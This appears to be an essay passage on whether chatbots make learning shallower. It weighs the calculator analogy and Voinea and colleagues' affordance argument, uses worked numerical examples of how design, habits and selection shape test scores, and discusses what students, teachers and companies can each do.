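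People often compare chatbots to calculators. In the 1970s, some teachers feared that children would be unable to count if their calculators' batteries ran out. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that schools adapted to calculators by changing what they tested, and that AI is a more extreme version of the same thing. Voinea and colleagues cite four reviews of research on calculators and other computer tools in mathematics, which found mostly positive effects. The gains were largest when teachers built lessons around the calculator. Students who practised with calculators and took tests without them gained little but didn't lose anything. That last result differs from what Bastani found with GPT Base.

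Voinea and colleagues think the analogy fails because a calculator does only one stage of a task. Suppose Daniel and five friends have a restaurant bill of £126.

| Stage | With a calculator | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the problem | Daniel decides what to add up and what to divide by | The chatbot can work this out from a photo of the bill |
| Doing the calculation | The calculator divides 126 by 6 | The chatbot divides 126 by 6 |
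| Interpreting the result | Daniel decides whether £21 each makes sense | The chatbot can explain why £21 each makes sense |

Daniel still has to understand the problem when he uses a calculator, but he can hand all three stages to a chatbot. The chatbot's answer also looks complete, so he has less reason to work on it further, and he may find it hard to tell if it is wrong. Simon Willison, the programmer who called language models a "calculator for words", credits Andy Baio with spotting another flaw in the comparison, that calculators give the same answer every time. Willison also warned that language models are much harder to use than they look. More accurate models would mislead users less often, but they could make it more tempting to hand everything over.

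The argument from affordances can be put in five steps:

1. Tools make some actions easier than others.
2. People tend to do what a tool makes easy.
3. A chatbot makes it easy to hand over a whole chain of reasoning.
4. People who hand it over skip work that builds knowledge.
5. So chatbot users will tend to learn less, unless the design, their teachers or their own habits counteract this.

The third step needs more support than Voinea and colleagues give it. A chatbot makes it as easy to type "test me on heart valves" as "explain heart valves". If people rarely ask for a test, it may be because they have a deadline, or because answering questions is hard work with any tool. The paper is a conceptual argument with no new data. It also relies on reviews that report general benefits from chatbots, including the retracted one by Wang and Fan.

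Experiments that change a tool's design can test whether the tool influences how people use it. Students in Lehmann's study, for example, asked for more solutions when they could copy and paste, though their test results hardly changed overall.

### The same chatbot with different users

An invented example shows how much can depend on use. Suppose a large group of people study the heart for an hour and take a test a week later without help. Readers average 60 out of 100. Of the chatbot users, 70% ask for answers and score 50, while 30% ask the chatbot to test them and score 70. The chatbot users' average is

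0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 70 = 56

A researcher would report that the chatbot lowers scores by four points. If the shares were reversed, the average would be

0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 70 = 64

Now the chatbot appears to raise scores by four points, although neither the chatbot nor the score for each way of using it has changed. The two groups of learners score the same when exactly half of the chatbot users test themselves. Two schools could therefore get opposite results from the same chatbot and both be correct.

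Neither average shows whether the tool is to blame, because readers have habits too. Some only read, and others close the book and test themselves. Here are two ways the readers could have averaged 60:

| Group | Score without self-testing | Score with self-testing | Share who test themselves | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | 50 | 70 | 30% | 56 |
| Readers, first possibility | 50 | 70 | 50% | 60 |
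| Readers, second possibility | 55 | 75 | 25% | 60 |

In the first case, people with the same habits score equally well with either tool, and readers score higher only because more of them test themselves. In the second, using the chatbot lowers everyone's score by five points, whatever their habits. Only the second case would support the claim that the loss persists however people use the chatbot. Researchers would have to assign both the tool and the habit at random to distinguish the two cases.

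The experiment by Kreijkes and colleagues allows a rough comparison of this kind, because one group of pupils took notes from the text alone and another took notes and also used a chatbot. Three days later, the first group got 54% of the literal retention questions right and the second 48%. The two groups had done about equally well on the passages they studied with the chatbot alone, so they were probably similar to begin with.

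The chatbot may have lowered pupils' scores by changing how they took notes. About a quarter of the pupils who used the chatbot and also took notes took most of those notes from its replies, so this comparison isn't between pupils who took notes in the same way.

### When design changes the shares

The notes illustrate the first complication in the invented example, which is that the tool can affect how people use it. Suppose the company adds an offer to test the user after every answer, and the share of users who test themselves rises from 30% to 60%. The average becomes

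0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 70 = 62

The new design has raised scores by six points entirely by changing what people do. A researcher who tried to isolate the design's effect by comparing users with the same habits would find none, because people who ask for answers score 50 with either version and people who test themselves score 70.

So "the tool or its use" is often a false choice. In the original example, the four-point loss disappears if the company changes the design enough, or if enough users change their habits unprompted. Both the design and the habits cause the loss, and showing that one matters doesn't make the other less important.

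### When the self-testers are stronger students

The second complication is selection, because the people who tested themselves and scored 20 points higher may have been stronger students to begin with. Suppose 12 of those points came from their ability and only 8 from testing themselves.

Reversing the shares means that 40% of users switch from asking for answers to testing themselves. They are not the stronger students, so their scores rise from 50 to 58, not to 70. The new average is

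0.3 × 50 + 0.4 × 58 + 0.3 × 70 = 59.2

The change raises chatbot users' score by 3.2 points instead of eight, which still leaves them slightly below readers. They would catch up only if testing accounted for at least ten of the 20 points. If it accounted for none, changing the shares would not raise their score.

It is not known how much self-testing with a chatbot helps. It probably helps somewhat, because recall practice improved memory in experiments that assigned it at random. But the habits that researchers have imposed on chatbot users have helped little or not at all, which is a reason to expect a gain of less than the full 20 points.

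### Who should act

If the tool is neutral, whoever chooses the method is responsible for the harm. That is mainly the teacher in a classroom, and mainly Daniel when he studies alone. The company would have little responsibility beyond keeping its chatbot cheap and reliable, unless it also writes instructions that determine how the chatbot teaches.

If chatbots have a built-in tendency to make knowledge shallow, better habits can reduce the harm but not remove it. Teachers and learners should then use something else when depth matters. Daniel, for example, could ask a chatbot for the normal resting heart rate but read several sources on whether his father should take aspirin. A company could do little to fix the problem without changing the basic service a chatbot offers.

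If the tool only makes some uses more likely than others, students, teachers and companies can all act. Voinea and colleagues propose that students develop four epistemic virtues (traits of a good thinker) with support from teachers and companies. The table adapts their proposals to Daniel.

| Virtue | What Daniel can do | What his teacher can do | What the company can build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patience | Try to explain the leaking valve before he asks | Require an outline before students use a chatbot | A study mode that gives hints before solutions |
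| Reflective engagement | Ask for the strongest objection to an answer | Have students criticise and edit an answer | Questions that make users reconsider an answer |
| Intellectual vigilance | Check advice on aspirin against a medical guideline | Set fact-checking exercises | Visible sources and levels of confidence |
| Intellectual humility | Treat the chatbot as a partner that can be wrong, and accept that he can be too | Organise debates and peer review | Several competing answers to compare |

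These virtues reasonably describe what Daniel owes himself if he wants to understand the heart, though he owes himself much less if he only wants to know when a pharmacy closes. But nobody has shown that teaching the virtues changes how people use chatbots. Patience also depends on Daniel realising that he hasn't understood something, and he may not realise this after reading a clear answer. A pupil with three assignments due tomorrow may know what patience requires and still ask for the answers.

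Teachers can change what a student gains by pasting in a chatbot's text. Voinea and colleagues imagine two teachers who set the same essay. One gives no guidance on chatbots and rewards structure and fluency, so a lightly edited chatbot essay can get a good mark. The other lets students use a chatbot only to explore ideas, and requires them to explain why they chose their argument, check at least one claim and discuss the finished essay. The second teacher's students can use the same chatbot, but they gain less by pasting in its text.

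This approach takes time and training. Voinea and colleagues expect schools with more resources to manage it better, and worry that pupils elsewhere will be left to accept whatever the chatbot gives them. A change to the chatbot would reach those pupils too, which is the best reason to ask companies to make one.

Companies also have the most information, because they can see what people ask and randomly assign different designs to large numbers of users. But they have an incentive to keep their products pleasant, and in several experiments people preferred the tool that taught them less. In Plato's story, Thamus tells Theuth that the inventor of an art is not the one to judge whether it helps or harms its users. For the same reason, independent researchers should test whether a new study mode works, using delayed tests that people take without the chatbot.
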